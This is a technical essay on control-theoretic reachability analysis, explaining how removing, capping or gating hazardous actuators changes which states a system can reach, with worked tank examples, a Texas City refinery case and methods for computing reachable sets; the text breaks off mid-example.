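# Reachability analysis of hazardous actuators: how limits on high-harm actions change which outcomes can be attained

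## Actuators, admissible controls and reachable sets

Reachability analysis is the branch of control theory that determines which states a system can reach, given where it starts and what its controls can do. Engineers use it to check aircraft, robots and automated vehicles for safety. Mitchell (2007), in *Comparing Forward and Backward Reachability as Tools for Safety Analysis*, takes a model of the system, a set of starting states and a set of unsafe states, and asks whether any path leads from a starting state to an unsafe one. The same tools apply to a question that is as much about policy as engineering, namely which outcomes become unreachable when someone removes, limits or locks the controls that can badly hurt people outside the system.

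### A plant with a pump and a vent

Take a chemical plant reduced to a single tank. A pump feeds flammable liquid in, and a vent lets liquid out to the open air. The *state* of the plant is the list of numbers that, together with the commands still to come, fixes what happens next. Two numbers will do for now: x₁, the cubic metres of liquid in the tank, and x₂, the cubic metres that have escaped through the vent. The *control* u is the command that the plant receives at each moment, with u₁ for the pump's rate and u₂ for the vent's, both in cubic metres per minute. The *dynamics* are the rule by which the state changes. Control theorists write the rule as x' = f(x,u), where x' is the rate of change of x, and in this plant it is plain bookkeeping:

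x₁' = u₁ − u₂
x₂' = u₂

An *actuator* is any channel through which a decision changes the world. This includes engineering actuators, such as the pump and the vent, as well as payment tools and DNA synthesisers. The *admissible controls*, written U, are the commands that the actuators are able and permitted to carry out. Suppose the pump can deliver from 0 to 2 cubic metres a minute and the vent can pass from 0 to 3, as long as there is liquid in the tank.

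A fault or a rule can shrink U, and the mathematics is the same for both. El-Kebir, Pirosmanishvili and Ornik (2022), in *Online Guaranteed Reachable Set Approximation for Systems with Changed Dynamics*, treat lost control authority as a smaller set of admissible controls inside the original one. A rule shrinks U only if something enforces it, so a notice taped to the vent handle does not shrink U, because the handle still works.

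The pump and the vent differ in who bears the consequences. An *externality* is an effect on people who had no part in the decision that caused it. For example, liquid from the vent can drift over a fence and reach the neighbors. A *hazard-class actuator* is one whose use can cause such people large harm. The term is a working label, since several literatures describe these devices but share no name for them.

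A plant similar to this one exploded on 23 March 2005 at BP's refinery in Texas City. *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* (2025), from the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), describes the accident. During a start-up, a distillation tower overfilled with flammable liquid. Three emergency relief valves opened and sent the liquid to a drum, and it shot out through the drum's stack, which was open to the atmosphere. The explosions and fires killed 15 people and injured 180. *Anatomy of a Tragedy*, in the trade magazine EHS Today, reports CSB estimates that the valves were open for six minutes, that about 51,900 gallons went into the drum, and that 7,600 gallons left the stack in about one minute.

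Every death occurred in or around contractor trailers, which BP had placed as close as 121 feet from the unit for easy access to work sites. The same valves and stack would have threatened far fewer people if the trailers had been a mile away. Whether an actuator belongs in the hazard class therefore depends on its surroundings as well as on the device.

### The forward reachable set

The *forward reachable set* contains every state that some sequence of admissible controls can bring about from a given start within a given time. In symbols, for a set of starting states X₀ and a horizon T:

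R(X₀, T, U) = { x(t) : 0 ≤ t ≤ T, x(0) in X₀, x' = f(x,u), u(s) in U at every moment s }

Terminology varies, but Mitchell uses "reach set" for the states that the system can occupy at exactly time T and "reach tube" for those it can occupy at any time up to T. Safety analysis needs the reach tube, because an overflow in the sixth minute matters even if the tank is half empty in the tenth. From here on, "reachable set" means the reach tube.

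If the plant starts with 10 cubic metres in the tank and none released, the pump can add at most 20 cubic metres in ten minutes, so x₁ + x₂ must end up between 10 and 30. Steady rates can produce any pair of non-negative numbers with a sum in that range, so the reachable set consists of exactly those pairs. It includes a tank holding 30 cubic metres with none released, and an empty tank with all 30 cubic metres released.

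If the tank overflows at 40 cubic metres, overflow is outside the ten-minute reachable set. It becomes reachable if the horizon is extended to fifteen minutes, or if the tank starts with 20 cubic metres instead of 10. In both cases, halving the pump's maximum rate makes it unreachable again. A claim that a state "cannot happen" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the initial state, the horizon and U.

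A reachable set does not show how likely each state is. It includes a state if even one admissible sequence of commands leads there, so the set is the same whether operators open a vent every day or have vowed never to open it. Treating random noise as another input does not help. *Probabilistic Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Control Systems* (Jafarpour, Liu and Chen, 2024) gives the example of a system driven only by noise, whose classical reachable set is the entire state space after any length of time, however short. The paper instead uses a probabilistic reachable set, a region that contains the state with probability at least 1 − δ for some small δ. This bound must hold for every admissible input, so the probability describes the noise and not what the operator will do. That suits an analyst who fears a broken or hostile controller, whose habits are hard to estimate, but it does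 not show how often the vent will actually open.

### Possible failure and unavoidable failure

Analysts also work backwards, from a *dangerous set* D of states that count as a catastrophe. For the plant, let D contain every state with 40 cubic metres or more in the tank, or 5 or more released. There are two backward questions, and people often confuse them:

- From which states is failure possible? These are the states from which some admissible control leads into D within the horizon.
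- From which states is failure unavoidable? These are the states from which every admissible control leads into D within the horizon.

In the plant as described so far, the operator can prevent overflow until the moment it happens, because the pump can be stopped at once. Real pumps and feed lines take time to stop. Suppose for now that the vent is locked shut and that the inflow can fall by at most half a cubic metre per minute in each minute. An inflow of q cubic metres per minute then takes 2q minutes to stop, during which q² cubic metres enter the tank. At full inflow, stopping takes 4 minutes and adds 4 cubic metres.

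A tank holding 35 cubic metres at full inflow will overflow if the operator does nothing, but will settle at 39 if the operator shuts down now. A tank holding 37 will overflow whatever the operator does, and an immediate shutdown only delays the overflow from a minute and a half to two minutes. Over a ten-minute horizon that starts at full inflow, overflow is possible if the tank initially holds at least 20 cubic metres and unavoidable if it holds at least 36.

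De Doná and Lévine (2013), in *On Barriers in State and Input Constrained Nonlinear Systems*, give the example of a particle moving toward a wall too fast for its limited thrust to turn it away in time. Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, uses the same problem to criticize safety checks based only on distance, since a robot can be well clear of an obstacle but already unable to avoid hitting it.

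The *viable set* contains the states from which some admissible control keeps the system out of D. It is the complement of the second set. Many authors call it the viability kernel, and *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses "unviability kernel" for the states where failure is unavoidable with high probability. The viable set can shrink but not grow as the horizon lengthens. The tank with 37 cubic metres is viable over one minute but not over two. Unlocking the vent would save the tank but would release a little over 1 cubic metre, so a hazard-class actuator can also prevent failure.

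Which backward reachable set matters depends on who controls the system. Mitchell proved that a system is safe under all inputs exactly when no starting state belongs to the first set, the states from which some input leads to D. This is equivalent to the forward reachable set missing D. He also proved that a safe input exists exactly when no starting state belongs to the second set, the states from which every input leads to D. This weaker result is enough for a competent operator who wants to keep the plant safe, but not for a controller that may be faulty or malicious, because that controller may not choose the safe input.

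The second question is also easy to get wrong, as Mitchell shows with a system on a line. The state x drifts left at a speed that the control can set anywhere between 1 and 3, and D is the stretch from −1 to 0. Every path from x = 1 runs through D, but the fastest path leaves D before the slowest one arrives, so there is no single moment when all the paths are inside. An analyst who tests one moment at a time would therefore wrongly pass x = 1 as safe, so the test has to cover the whole time interval at once.

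The term "backward reachable set" can mean either collection of states. *Decomposition of Reachable Sets and Tubes for a Class of Nonlinear Systems* (2016) calls the first kind "maximal" and the second "minimal", because the control makes the set as large or as small as it can. *A Forward Reachability Perspective on Control Barrier Functions and Discount Factors* (2023) uses "viable" in a different sense from the one above, for the maximal forward set, which safety engineers usually check against D.

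Disturbances complicate the definitions further. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, consider two aircraft that must stay five miles apart and treat the second pilot's moves as a disturbance. They define the effective unsafe set as the states from which the disturbance can force a failure despite the first pilot's best efforts. Wetzlinger and Althoff (2023), in *Backward Reachability Analysis of Perturbed Continuous-Time Linear Systems Using Set Propagation*, found that definitions in the literature differ in whether the control or the disturbance comes first. They replaced "maximal" and "minimal" with "for all" and "there exists" in the names of their sets, which is probably the best approach for comparing results across papers.

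### Inner and outer approximations

For most systems nobody can compute these sets exactly, so analysts approximate them from the outside and the inside. An *outer approximation* contains every reachable state and usually some unreachable ones. An *inner approximation* contains only reachable states, but usually not all of them.

The square in which x₁ and x₂ each run from 0 to 30 is an outer approximation of the plant's original ten-minute set. It includes a state with 30 cubic metres in the tank and 30 outside, which would take 50 cubic metres of pumping. The pairs that sum to exactly 10 form an inner approximation, since the operator can produce them with the pump off.

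Outer and inner approximations support different claims. If an outer approximation does not intersect D, no admissible command leads to D within the horizon. If it does intersect D, D may still be unreachable. An inner approximation that intersects D proves that D is reachable, but one that does not leaves the question open. Simulation behaves like a very thin inner approximation because each run traces one path, so, as Mitchell observes, it can disprove safety but cannot prove it. Inner approximations also show what a system can certainly do, which is why El-Kebir and colleagues want them for systems that have lost part of their control authority, such as damaged vehicles.

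| Claim about the plant | Set in question | Approximation that can prove it |
|---|---|---|
| No admissible control leads to D | Forward reachable set | Outer |
| The plant can still get to a safe shutdown | Forward reachable set | Inner |
| From this state, some control avoids D | Viable set | Inner |
| From this state, every control leads to D | Viable set | Outer |

The viable set is the complement of the set of states that cannot avoid an unsafe target, so an outer approximation of one gives an inner approximation of the other. Wetzlinger and Althoff use an outer approximation of these unavoidable states, which gives an inner approximation of the viable set. Some numerical methods give neither an inner nor an outer approximation. According to *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025), a viability kernel computed on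 a finite grid may err in both directions and may classify unsafe states as safe.

### Forms of restriction

Restricting an actuator changes U but not the dynamics. The bluntest restriction is removal, such as welding the vent shut so that u₂ is always 0. In practice, removal often comes with a substitute. After Texas City, the American Petroleum Institute revised its guidance on pressure relief, and the 2014 edition required inherently safer alternatives to atmospheric discharge wherever a flammable vapour cloud might explode. The CSB had recommended flares, which burn the discharge.

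A cap can limit the size of a command or its total use. *Approximation of the Set of Integrable Trajectories of the Control Systems* (2021) calls the first a geometric constraint and the second an integral constraint, and notes that the second is inevitable wherever control consumes a resource such as fuel or money. Some systems have both. *On the Robustness of the Integrable Trajectories of the Control Systems* (2021) points out that an integral constraint does not bound the control at any given instant, so the two are not interchangeable.

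A vent limited to half a cubic metre a minute can release at most 5 cubic metres in ten minutes. A total allowance of 5 cubic metres sets the same ten-minute maximum, but the vent could discharge all of it in the first 100 seconds. The rate limit prevents that burst but allows the release to continue, reaching 30 cubic metres in an hour. A burst is probably the greater danger with an explosive vapour, while the total released matters more with a poison that builds up in soil.

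Spacecraft planners routinely work under total caps because a thruster has limited propellant. Hunter and D'Amico (2026), in *Fast Fuel-Optimal Constrained Impulsive Control with Application to Distributed Spacecraft*, define the reachable set for a fuel budget c as all the changes of state that manoeuvres using at most c in total can produce. The least fuel needed for a desired change is the smallest c whose set includes that change. In their linear model, before they add operational constraints, the set grows in proportion to the budget.

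The remaining form is a *gate*, a mechanism that lets the actuator operate only when stated conditions hold. U then becomes U(x), a set of permitted commands that varies with the state and may also vary with time. Gates make the analysis harder. Hunter and D'Amico explain that earlier reachable-set methods for spacecraft assumed every action was permissible regardless of the state, the time or the order of manoeuvres. Constraints on state and time break that assumption, so Hunter and D'Amico divide the plan into a sequence of single manoeuvres and check the constraints at the state that follows each one.

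A total cap becomes a gate if the state includes a running count of use. In the plant, x₂ is already such a count, so a vent that closes permanently just before x₂ reaches 5 enforces the allowance. The relief valves at Texas City were also gates. They opened when pressure in the tower was high, regardless of the flammable liquid in the line or the trailers near the stack.

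## How removing or limiting an actuator removes reachable states

Suppose a restriction reduces the admissible controls U to a subset U′. Every sequence of commands drawn from U′ was already available under U, and the dynamics turn it into the same path as before. Every state reachable under U′ was therefore reachable under U, so the restriction cannot enlarge the reachable set. This property is called monotonicity, and Ayala and Da Silva (2018) observe it for a broad class of nonlinear systems in *Continuity of reachable sets of restricted affine control systems*.

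The proof assumes that the restriction only removes commands. A flare that replaces a vent is a new actuator and may reach states that the vent could not. Removing a heavy motor changes the machine's weight and therefore its dynamics. El-Kebir and colleagues simulated a ship that lost part of its rudder range and 5 percent of its speed. Its reachable set shrank but also shifted toward higher heading angles, so the new set is not guaranteed to lie inside the old one.

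Monotonicity applies to the backward sets too. With fewer commands, failure is possible from fewer states, but the operator can also avoid it from fewer states. A restriction therefore never makes a new catastrophe reachable from a given starting state, but it can make a catastrophe unavoidable that the operator could previously have avoided.

Monotonicity also does not guarantee that the reachable set shrinks. Some restrictions remove many commands without removing any reachable states. *Control in finite and infinite dimension* (Trélat, 2023) shows this for linear systems in continuous time, where the state's rate of change is a matrix times the state plus a matrix times the command. The states reachable at a given time are the same whether the commands range over a whole bounded set or only over its boundary. For example, a valve that can only be fully open or fully shut can match the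 effect of a half-open valve by switching back and forth. In such a system, a rule that forbids moderate use of an actuator but permits full use removes no reachable states.

### Unlimited commands and the rank test

The classical test for whether an actuator matters assumes that commands can be as large as the operator likes. Write a linear system in steps as

x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k)

where the matrix A describes how the state evolves on its own, and column b_j of B gives the direction in which actuator j pushes. One step after a push along b_j, the dynamics have carried its effect to Ab_j, and a step later to A²b_j. Starting from zero, the system can reach exactly the combinations of these directions. For a state with n components, powers of A from the nth onward add no new directions, so it is enough to examine the Kalman matrix (B, AB, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B). Its rank is the number of independent directions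 it contains. Trélat proves the continuous-time version: the system can get from any state to any other, in any positive time, exactly when the rank is n.

Removing an actuator deletes its columns from the Kalman matrix. If the rank stays the same, every reachable state remains reachable. One of Trélat's exercises is a train of two cars joined by a spring, with a force on the second car only. That force can bring both cars to any positions and speeds if the spring has any stiffness. If the first car also had a motor, removing that motor would not make any state unreachable by this test. Without the spring, removing the motor would leave no way to control the first car.

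When removing an actuator lowers the rank of the controllability matrix, the system splits into a part that the remaining commands can steer and a part that they cannot affect. If the hazardous outcome depends only on the second part, no remaining command can cause it, however strong the command or long the time horizon. This guarantee is very strong but fragile, because even a very weak coupling can restore the rank.

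The rank test can miss a serious loss of control when actuators have limits, as real ones do. Du, Quan and colleagues (2014), in *Controllability Analysis for Multirotor Helicopter Rotor Degradation and Failure*, studied small helicopters with six rotors. Their model has eight states: height, three angles, and the rates at which these change. The rank is 8 with all rotors working and stays 8 after any one stops. Yet in the standard layout, where neighboring rotors spin in opposite directions, the craft becomes uncontrollable after any single rotor fails.

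A hexacopter can lose controllability when one rotor fails because each rotor can lift but cannot pull down. After the failure, the forces and torques balance in a hover only if the opposite rotor stops too, so any correction that needs that rotor to pull downward is unavailable. *Controllability Analysis and Degraded Control for a Class of Hexacopters* (2013) traces the problem to the rank test, which often assumes that commands can push at least a little in every direction. A pump that cannot run backwards also violates that assumption.

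Du and colleagues measure a six-rotor craft's spare control as the radius of the largest ball of forces and torques that the rotors can produce, centred on those needed to hover. In the standard layout, the radius falls from 1.49 to 0 when a rotor fails. With a different arrangement of spin directions, the radius starts lower, at 1.13, but the craft stays controllable after losing any one of four particular rotors. Losing either of the other two makes it uncontrollable. Both layouts have the same number of rotors, of the same strength, so whether the remaining rotors can make up for a lost one depends on how they are arranged.

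### Adding up reach under caps

With bounded commands, the useful question is how far the system can go in a given direction. Let c be a list of weights on the state variables, and c′x the weighted sum. The weights (0, 1), for example, pick out x₂. Suppose the system starts at zero and each actuator has its own cap, |u_j| ≤ r_j. Applying the update rule k times gives

x(k) = Bu(k−1) + ABu(k−2) + … + Aᵏ⁻¹Bu(0)

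Multiply both sides by c′. A command u_j that has passed through the dynamics i times contributes c′Aⁱb_j times u_j. Since the caps are independent, the operator can choose each command separately, and the best choice is full power in whichever direction makes the product positive. That contributes r_j|c′Aⁱb_j|. The furthest reach in direction c is therefore

h(c) = Σ_i Σ_j r_j |c′Aⁱb_j|

with i running from 0 to k−1 and j over the actuators. The system can also wait at zero before it moves, so h(c) is the furthest reach at any time up to step k.

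The same result has a geometric form. *Algorithmic Verification of Continuous and Hybrid Systems* (2014) writes one step from a set P as AP ⊕ BV, where V is the set of commands and ⊕ is the Minkowski sum, which adds every point of one set to every point of the other. *BDD for Complete Characterization of a Safety Violation in Linear Systems* (2023) uses this to split a reachable set into the motion without inputs and the effect of the inputs at each step. A nonzero starting state x(0) therefore only adds c′Aᵏx(0) to the reach at step k.

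The function h is the support function of the set. *The Curious Case of Integrator Reach Sets, Part I* (2021) uses the fact that the support function of a Minkowski sum is the sum of the support functions, which is why each actuator has its own term. *Boundary and Taxonomy of Integrator Reach Sets* (2021) notes that the support function uniquely determines a closed, bounded, convex set, so working with h loses no information about such a set.

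In the formula, removing actuator j lowers the reach in direction c by its cap r_j times the sum of |c′Aⁱb_j| over the time steps i. Halving the cap lowers the reach by half as much. The loss is zero only if every c′Aⁱb_j is zero. Any actuator that affects the state has a nonzero term in at least one direction, so under independent caps, removing it eliminates some reachable states. Whether those include the dangerous ones depends on the particular system and its caps.

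### Two connected tanks

Let x₁ and x₂ be the amounts of gas, above the normal level, in two connected tanks. In each step the first tank passes half its excess to the second, and the second loses half its excess to the outside. A harmless pump u_s serves the first tank and a hazard-class pump u_h serves the second. Each can add or withdraw up to one unit per step, so both caps are 1:

x₁ becomes 0.5x₁ + u_s
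x₂ becomes 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + u_h

The hazardous pump contributes 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on to the reach of x₂, for a total of 2. The harmless pump has no immediate effect on x₂, but through the connection it contributes 0.5, 0.5, 0.375, 0.25 and so on, also for a total of 2.

| Steps | Furthest x₂ with u_s alone | Furthest x₂ with u_h alone | Furthest x₂ with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
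| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.75 | 2.75 |
| 4 | 1.375 | 1.875 | 3.25 |
| 5 | 1.625 | 1.94 | 3.56 |
| Limit | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The system approaches the limits but never reaches them. The limit of x₁ is 2 with or without the hazardous pump, because nothing flows from the second tank to the first.

If the danger is x₂ ≥ 3, removing u_h prevents it, because x₂ stays below 2 with u_s alone. Capping u_h at 0.5 also prevents it, but with no margin, because x₂ then approaches 3 without reaching it. More generally, x₂ always stays below 3 if the two caps add up to 1.5 or less. A designer can therefore restrict either pump or both, and choosing among such caps is an optimization problem.

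If the danger is x₂ ≥ 1.5, removing u_h does not make it unreachable. The harmless pump still fills the first tank, which feeds the second through the connection, and x₂ passes 1.5 at the fifth step. With both pumps, it would pass 1.5 at the second step, so the removal delays the danger by three steps. That delay may be useful if someone is watching the gauge.

Removing the hazardous pump keeps x₂ below 3 only because the harmless pump has a cap. Without u_h the rank is still 2, so an unlimited u_s could bring x₂ to 3 in two steps with a first command of 6. Raising the cap on u_s above 1.5 would also make x₂ ≥ 3 reachable again, although more slowly. Whoever removes a hazardous actuator therefore has to keep enforcing limits on the harmless ones that can substitute for it. The same applies when a software agent loses one tool but keeps another that can do the same job.

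Substitution is even stronger when actuators share a resource. Suppose both pumps draw on one power supply, so that |u_s| + |u_h| can be at most 1 in each step. The operator gives all the power to whichever pump has more effect at that moment, and the limit of x₂ is 3. Either pump alone could still approach 2, so removing u_h lowers the limit by 1 rather than 2, because the other pump can use the freed power. The additive formula does not apply because it assumes independent caps.

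### Horizon and delay

With both pumps running, x₂ can reach at most 2.75 in three steps but 3.25 in four, so a safety check that covered only three steps would miss that x₂ ≥ 3 is reachable. A short horizon also exaggerates the effect of removing u_h, which eliminates the entire reach of x₂ after one step but only half of it in the long run.

The reachable levels are bounded only because the tanks leak. If the second tank kept its gas, x₂ would become 0.5x₁ + x₂ + u_h, and the harmless pump's contributions would be 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on, rising toward 1 instead of fading. That pump alone would push the level past 3 at the fifth step and eventually past any level, so caps on such a system would only delay the danger.

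A cap can also set a minimum time for reaching a state. Trélat points out that a system can reach a different state arbitrarily fast with unlimited commands, but not with bounded ones. His example is a car that drives forward at constant speed and can turn at a rate of at most M. It can reach all positions and headings close to its starting point only if it has longer than 2π/M, the time it needs for a full circle at the maximum turning rate. Halving that rate doubles the time.

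In *Characterizing Controllability and Observability for Systems with Locality, Communication, and Actuation Constraints*, Conger, Lin and colleagues (2024) measured the volume of states that a linear system can reach with one unit of total control effort. They found conditions under which slowing communication or limiting each controller to local information leaves that volume unchanged. Delaying the actuators reduced it gradually. In the tank example, delaying both pumps by two steps has the same effect as shortening the horizon by two steps. Keeping information from a controller may therefore leave its reach intact, so isolation may not be a substitute for limits on the actuators themselves.

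### When contributions do not add

The additive formula requires linear dynamics, which the chemical plant does not quite have because its vent can release only the liquid in the tank. If the tank starts with 10 cubic metres, the plant can release up to 30 in ten minutes, but only 10 without the pump and none without the vent. Removing the pump therefore reduces the maximum release by 20 cubic metres and removing the vent reduces it by 30, and these reductions add up to more than the original maximum of 30. The pump and the vent are complements, whereas the pumps in the two-tank example could partly replace each other. When two actuators are complements, restricting the harmless one can be a good way to limit the hazardous one.

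Trélat's Heisenberg system is a more extreme case. It has three coordinates and two commands:

x′ = u₁, y′ = u₂, z′ = u₁y − u₂x

Starting from zero, u₁ alone moves only x and u₂ alone moves only y, so z stays at zero in both cases. With both commands and no caps, the system can reach every point in three dimensions. For example, moving x forward by a, then y forward by a, then x back and y back returns both to zero but changes z by −2a². Parallel parking relies on the same effect, since a car cannot slide sideways but can end up beside where it started by alternating between driving and steering.

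Reviewing this system one actuator at a time would miss that reaching any state with z ≠ 0 requires both u₁ and u₂, since neither affects z when tested separately. Removing either one makes all of those states unreachable. In a linear system that starts from zero, halving every actuator's cap halves the reach in every direction. In this system, it halves the reach in x and y but cuts the reach in z to a quarter, because z depends on the product of two movements.

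Engineers often analyze a nonlinear system by linearizing it, which means replacing it near some operating point with the best-fitting linear system. Linearizing the Heisenberg system at zero gives z′ = 0, so z appears unreachable. By Trélat's theorem, if the linearized system is controllable, the real one can reach every state near the operating point, but the converse is false. Engineers can therefore use a linearized model to prove that an actuator gives local control, but not to prove that removing one has made a state unreachable.

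### Small changes to a limit

No cap is exact, but over a finite horizon a small error in a cap usually has only a small effect on the reachable set. Ayala and Da Silva proved this for control-affine systems, in which the dynamics may be nonlinear in the state but each command enters as a simple multiplier. If the permitted commands form a closed, bounded, convex set, the set reachable up to time t varies continuously with the limits, the starting state and t. They measure the change by the Hausdorff distance, the furthest that any point of either set lies from the other set. They credit Lev Pontryagin with the linear case. *Convex Hulls of Reachable Sets* (2023) adds that small errors in the model of the dynamics also have small effects over a finite horizon.

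El-Kebir and colleagues bound how much the reachable set changes when actuator limits tighten, and their bounds grow with time. The set changes continuously with the limits, but a guaranteed bound can be much looser than the actual change. In one example, they reduced the command limits of a five-state system from ±1 to ±0.9 and calculated which states it could certainly still reach. The guaranteed range covered 88 percent of the true range for the first state variable but only 58 percent for the fifth. Each variable feeds into the later ones, so the uncertainty accumulates.

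A small change in an actuator's limit can make a safe system unsafe, even though the reachable set changes continuously with the limit. In the two-tank example, a cap of 0.5 on u_h keeps x₂ below 3 forever. Raising the cap to 0.51 barely enlarges the reachable set, but x₂ can then pass 3 at the eleventh step.

Over an unlimited time horizon, the reachable set can change abruptly with a small change in the cap. Take a system with one state, x′ = x − x³ + u, and a cap |u| ≤ r. With u = 0, it settles at −1 or 1. Starting from −1 with r = 0.38, it can never get past about −0.63. With r = 0.39, it can pass zero and get almost as far as 1.16, but it needs more than 30 units of time to reach zero. Over the first 20 units, both caps keep x below −0.5, so a test of that length would show little difference between them. A designer who wants a cap to confine the state indefinitely has to find the threshold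 by analysis and set the cap well below it.

Such jumps are typical of long-run behaviour. Lamb, Rasmussen and Rodrigues (2011), in *Topological bifurcations of minimal invariant sets for set-valued dynamical systems*, studied the smallest regions that a system cannot leave under any permitted command. They proved that two such regions cannot merge gradually as a limit changes. At a critical value, a region suddenly grows, appears or disappears. *On the structure of uniformly hyperbolic chain control sets* (2015) uses a related result that certain long-run sets vary only semicontinuously with the range of the controls, so they can change suddenly in one direction.

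Lamb, Rasmussen and Tey (2025), in *Bifurcations of the Hénon map with additive bounded noise*, show that a change in the dynamics can have the same effect. In simulations of a standard two-dimensional model with a fixed bound on the disturbance, raising one parameter from 0.59 to 0.60 split a single connected region into two. They also relate the critical size of the disturbance to a proposed measure of resilience, the largest disturbance under which a system is certain to stay in its original basin of attraction.

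## How reachable sets are computed

The formula for h(c) gives the exact reach of a linear system whose commands have independent caps. Most real systems are nonlinear, so engineers approximate their reachable sets numerically. Methods differ in how many state variables they can handle (their dimension limit) and in whether they produce an outer approximation, an inner one or neither.

### Set propagation

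Set propagation resembles simulation, except that each step moves a whole set of states. The computer needs a description of the set that stays simple, and a common choice is a *zonotope*. It has a centre c and a list of vectors g₁, …, g_p, its generators, and contains every point

c + α₁g₁ + … + α_p g_p, with each α_i between −1 and 1.

A zonotope in the plane is a parallelogram if it has two generators and a hexagon if it has three. For a linear system, each step multiplies the centre and generators by the system matrix A, then appends the generators of the command set. *Data-Driven Reachability of Nonlinear Lipschitz Systems via Koopman Operator Embeddings* (2026) gives these standard definitions.

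In the two-tank example, the command set is a square with generators (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the system can reach exactly that square in one step. In the next step, multiplying by A turns these generators into (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 0.5), and the new commands add (1, 0) and (0, 1). The largest reachable x₂ is the sum of the second entries, 0.5 + 0.5 + 0 + 1 = 2, which matches the earlier table. Halving the cap on u_h halves every generator that comes from u_h, so testing a new cap takes little work.

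The list grows by two generators per step, so programs occasionally replace it with a shorter one. The new zonotope must enclose the old one to remain an outer approximation, and this usually adds unreachable states. Later steps carry these states forward and add more, which is called the wrapping effect. Suppose a system rotates the plane by 45 degrees per step, and a program encloses the result in an upright square each time. After eight steps the true set is back where it started, but the computed square is 16 times as wide. Keeping the rotated generators instead of enclosing them in a square would introduce no error.

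Nonlinear systems add another source of error. *RAZeR* (2026) outlines the usual step: linearize the dynamics, multiply the zonotope by the resulting matrix, and enlarge the result to cover the linearization error. That error grows with the size of the set. For the function x³ near x = −1, it is at most 0.031 over a set of half-width 0.1, but up to 0.128 over a set twice as wide. Wider sets therefore expand faster. Splitting a set into pieces reduces the error, but the number of pieces can become unmanageable.

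A program can store an *ellipsoid* as just a centre and a symmetric matrix, however many steps it takes. In 100 dimensions that is 5,150 numbers, compared with 100,100 for a zonotope with 1,000 generators. But the Minkowski sum of two ellipsoids is generally not an ellipsoid, so the program must enclose the result in another ellipsoid at every step. The command set may also need enclosing. The smallest circle around the square of two-tank commands has radius 1.41, so a program using it would allow x₂ = 1.41 after one step, when the true limit is 1. *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (2025) notes that ellipsoids scale better to high dimensions but give more conservative results.

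Both representations can prove that a state is unreachable, provided the program accounts for rounding errors and the motion between time steps. According to *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates*, the computation required by many set-propagation methods grows only polynomially with the number of state variables. Linear systems with hundreds of variables are therefore practical to analyze, but strongly nonlinear systems are much harder.

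*Zonotents* (Kousik, 2026) attaches a probability density to a zonotope and discards its unlikely parts when shortening the list. One experiment bounds the probability that a cup of water with an unknown fill depth spills during a fast slide. Discarding unlikely states makes sense when the uncertainty comes from chance, but a hostile controller may choose exactly the commands that the density treats as unlikely.

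### Inner approximations

Shrinking an outer approximation by some arbitrary amount does not produce an inner one, because nobody knows how much of it is error. Ren, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Inner-approximate Reachability Computation via Zonotopic Boundary Analysis*, solve this by tracking the boundary. They consider systems of the form x′ = f(x), with no command input. Paths in such a system cannot cross, so the interior of a set stays inside and its boundary moves to the new boundary. Each time step has four parts:

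1. Extract the boundary of the current inner approximation and split it into small pieces.
2. Compute outer approximations of where the whole set goes and where each boundary piece goes.
3. Shrink the outer approximation of the whole set until it touches none of the boundary approximations.
4. Run the system backwards from the centre of the shrunken zonotope and check that it arrives inside the set from part 1.

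The shrunken zonotope does not touch the true boundary of the reachable set, so it lies either entirely inside the set or entirely outside it. Checking a single point of the zonotope shows which.

Ren and colleagues compared the method with the one in CORA, a reachability toolbox, on seven systems with 2 to 12 state variables. On a 12-variable system of tanks, the new method took 236 seconds and CORA took 1,835. The new method's result spanned at least 77 percent of the estimated true width along every axis, compared with 56 percent for CORA. CORA was slightly more accurate on one three-variable system. When Ren and colleagues extended the time horizon for the 12 tanks from 60 to 100, CORA produced no inner approximation, and the new method's coverage fell to 49 percent. Accumulated errors shrink the inner approximation, so it remains valid but becomes less informative.

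The number of facets on the boundary also limits the dimension in which reachable sets can be computed. In 12 dimensions, a box has 24 facets, but a zonotope with 24 generators in general position has about 5 million.

An analyst can still apply the method to a controlled system by treating each command as an extra state variable that never changes. The result then covers only the states the system can reach under constant commands. Those states are certainly reachable, but reaching others may require commands that vary over time.

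### Reusing a reachable set after losing control authority

A damaged vehicle may not have time to recompute its reachable set. El-Kebir and colleagues' method instead adjusts a set computed in advance for the intact system.

Let ε be the furthest that any command in the original set U lies from the nearest command in the reduced set U′. Take any path of the original system and, at each moment, replace its command with one from U′ that is at most ε away. The new path starts at the same state and gradually drifts from the original. Let e_i be the gap in state variable i. The designer finds functions that bound its growth:

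|e_i′| ≤ a_i(t) w_i(|e_i|, ε) + b_i(t)

Integrating this with an extension of Bihari's inequality gives a bound on the gap itself:

|e_i(t)| ≤ η_i(t) = G_i⁻¹[ G_i(∫b_i) + ∫a_i ], where G_i(r) = ∫ ds / w_i(s, ε)

The integrals of a_i and b_i run from the start to time t. If the gap grows no faster than L|e| + Mε, for constants L and M, the bound is (Mε/L)(e^{Lt} − 1).

To compute an inner approximation, the method deletes every point of the original set that lies within η of its boundary, measured separately along each axis. The remaining points are reachable with the reduced commands. The proof compares the two sets one axis at a time, which would not reveal a hole inside the reduced set. Linear systems with convex command sets have convex reachable sets and therefore no holes, but strongly nonlinear systems need a separate check for them.

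For an outer approximation, the method inflates the original set by a bound that uses ε + 2δ in place of ε, where δ is the size of the largest command. This is useful when the dynamics have also changed. When only the commands have shrunk, the original set is already an outer approximation by monotonicity. Because the inflated set contains the original one, the analyst can never use it to prove that a cap has made a state unreachable. That requires recomputing the set with U′.

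El-Kebir and colleagues' main example is the ship whose rudder loses part of its range. With heading x₁, turning rate x₂, speed v, length l and rudder angle u, the model is

x₁′ = x₂
x₂′ = −(v/2l)(x₂ + x₂³) + (v²/2l²)u

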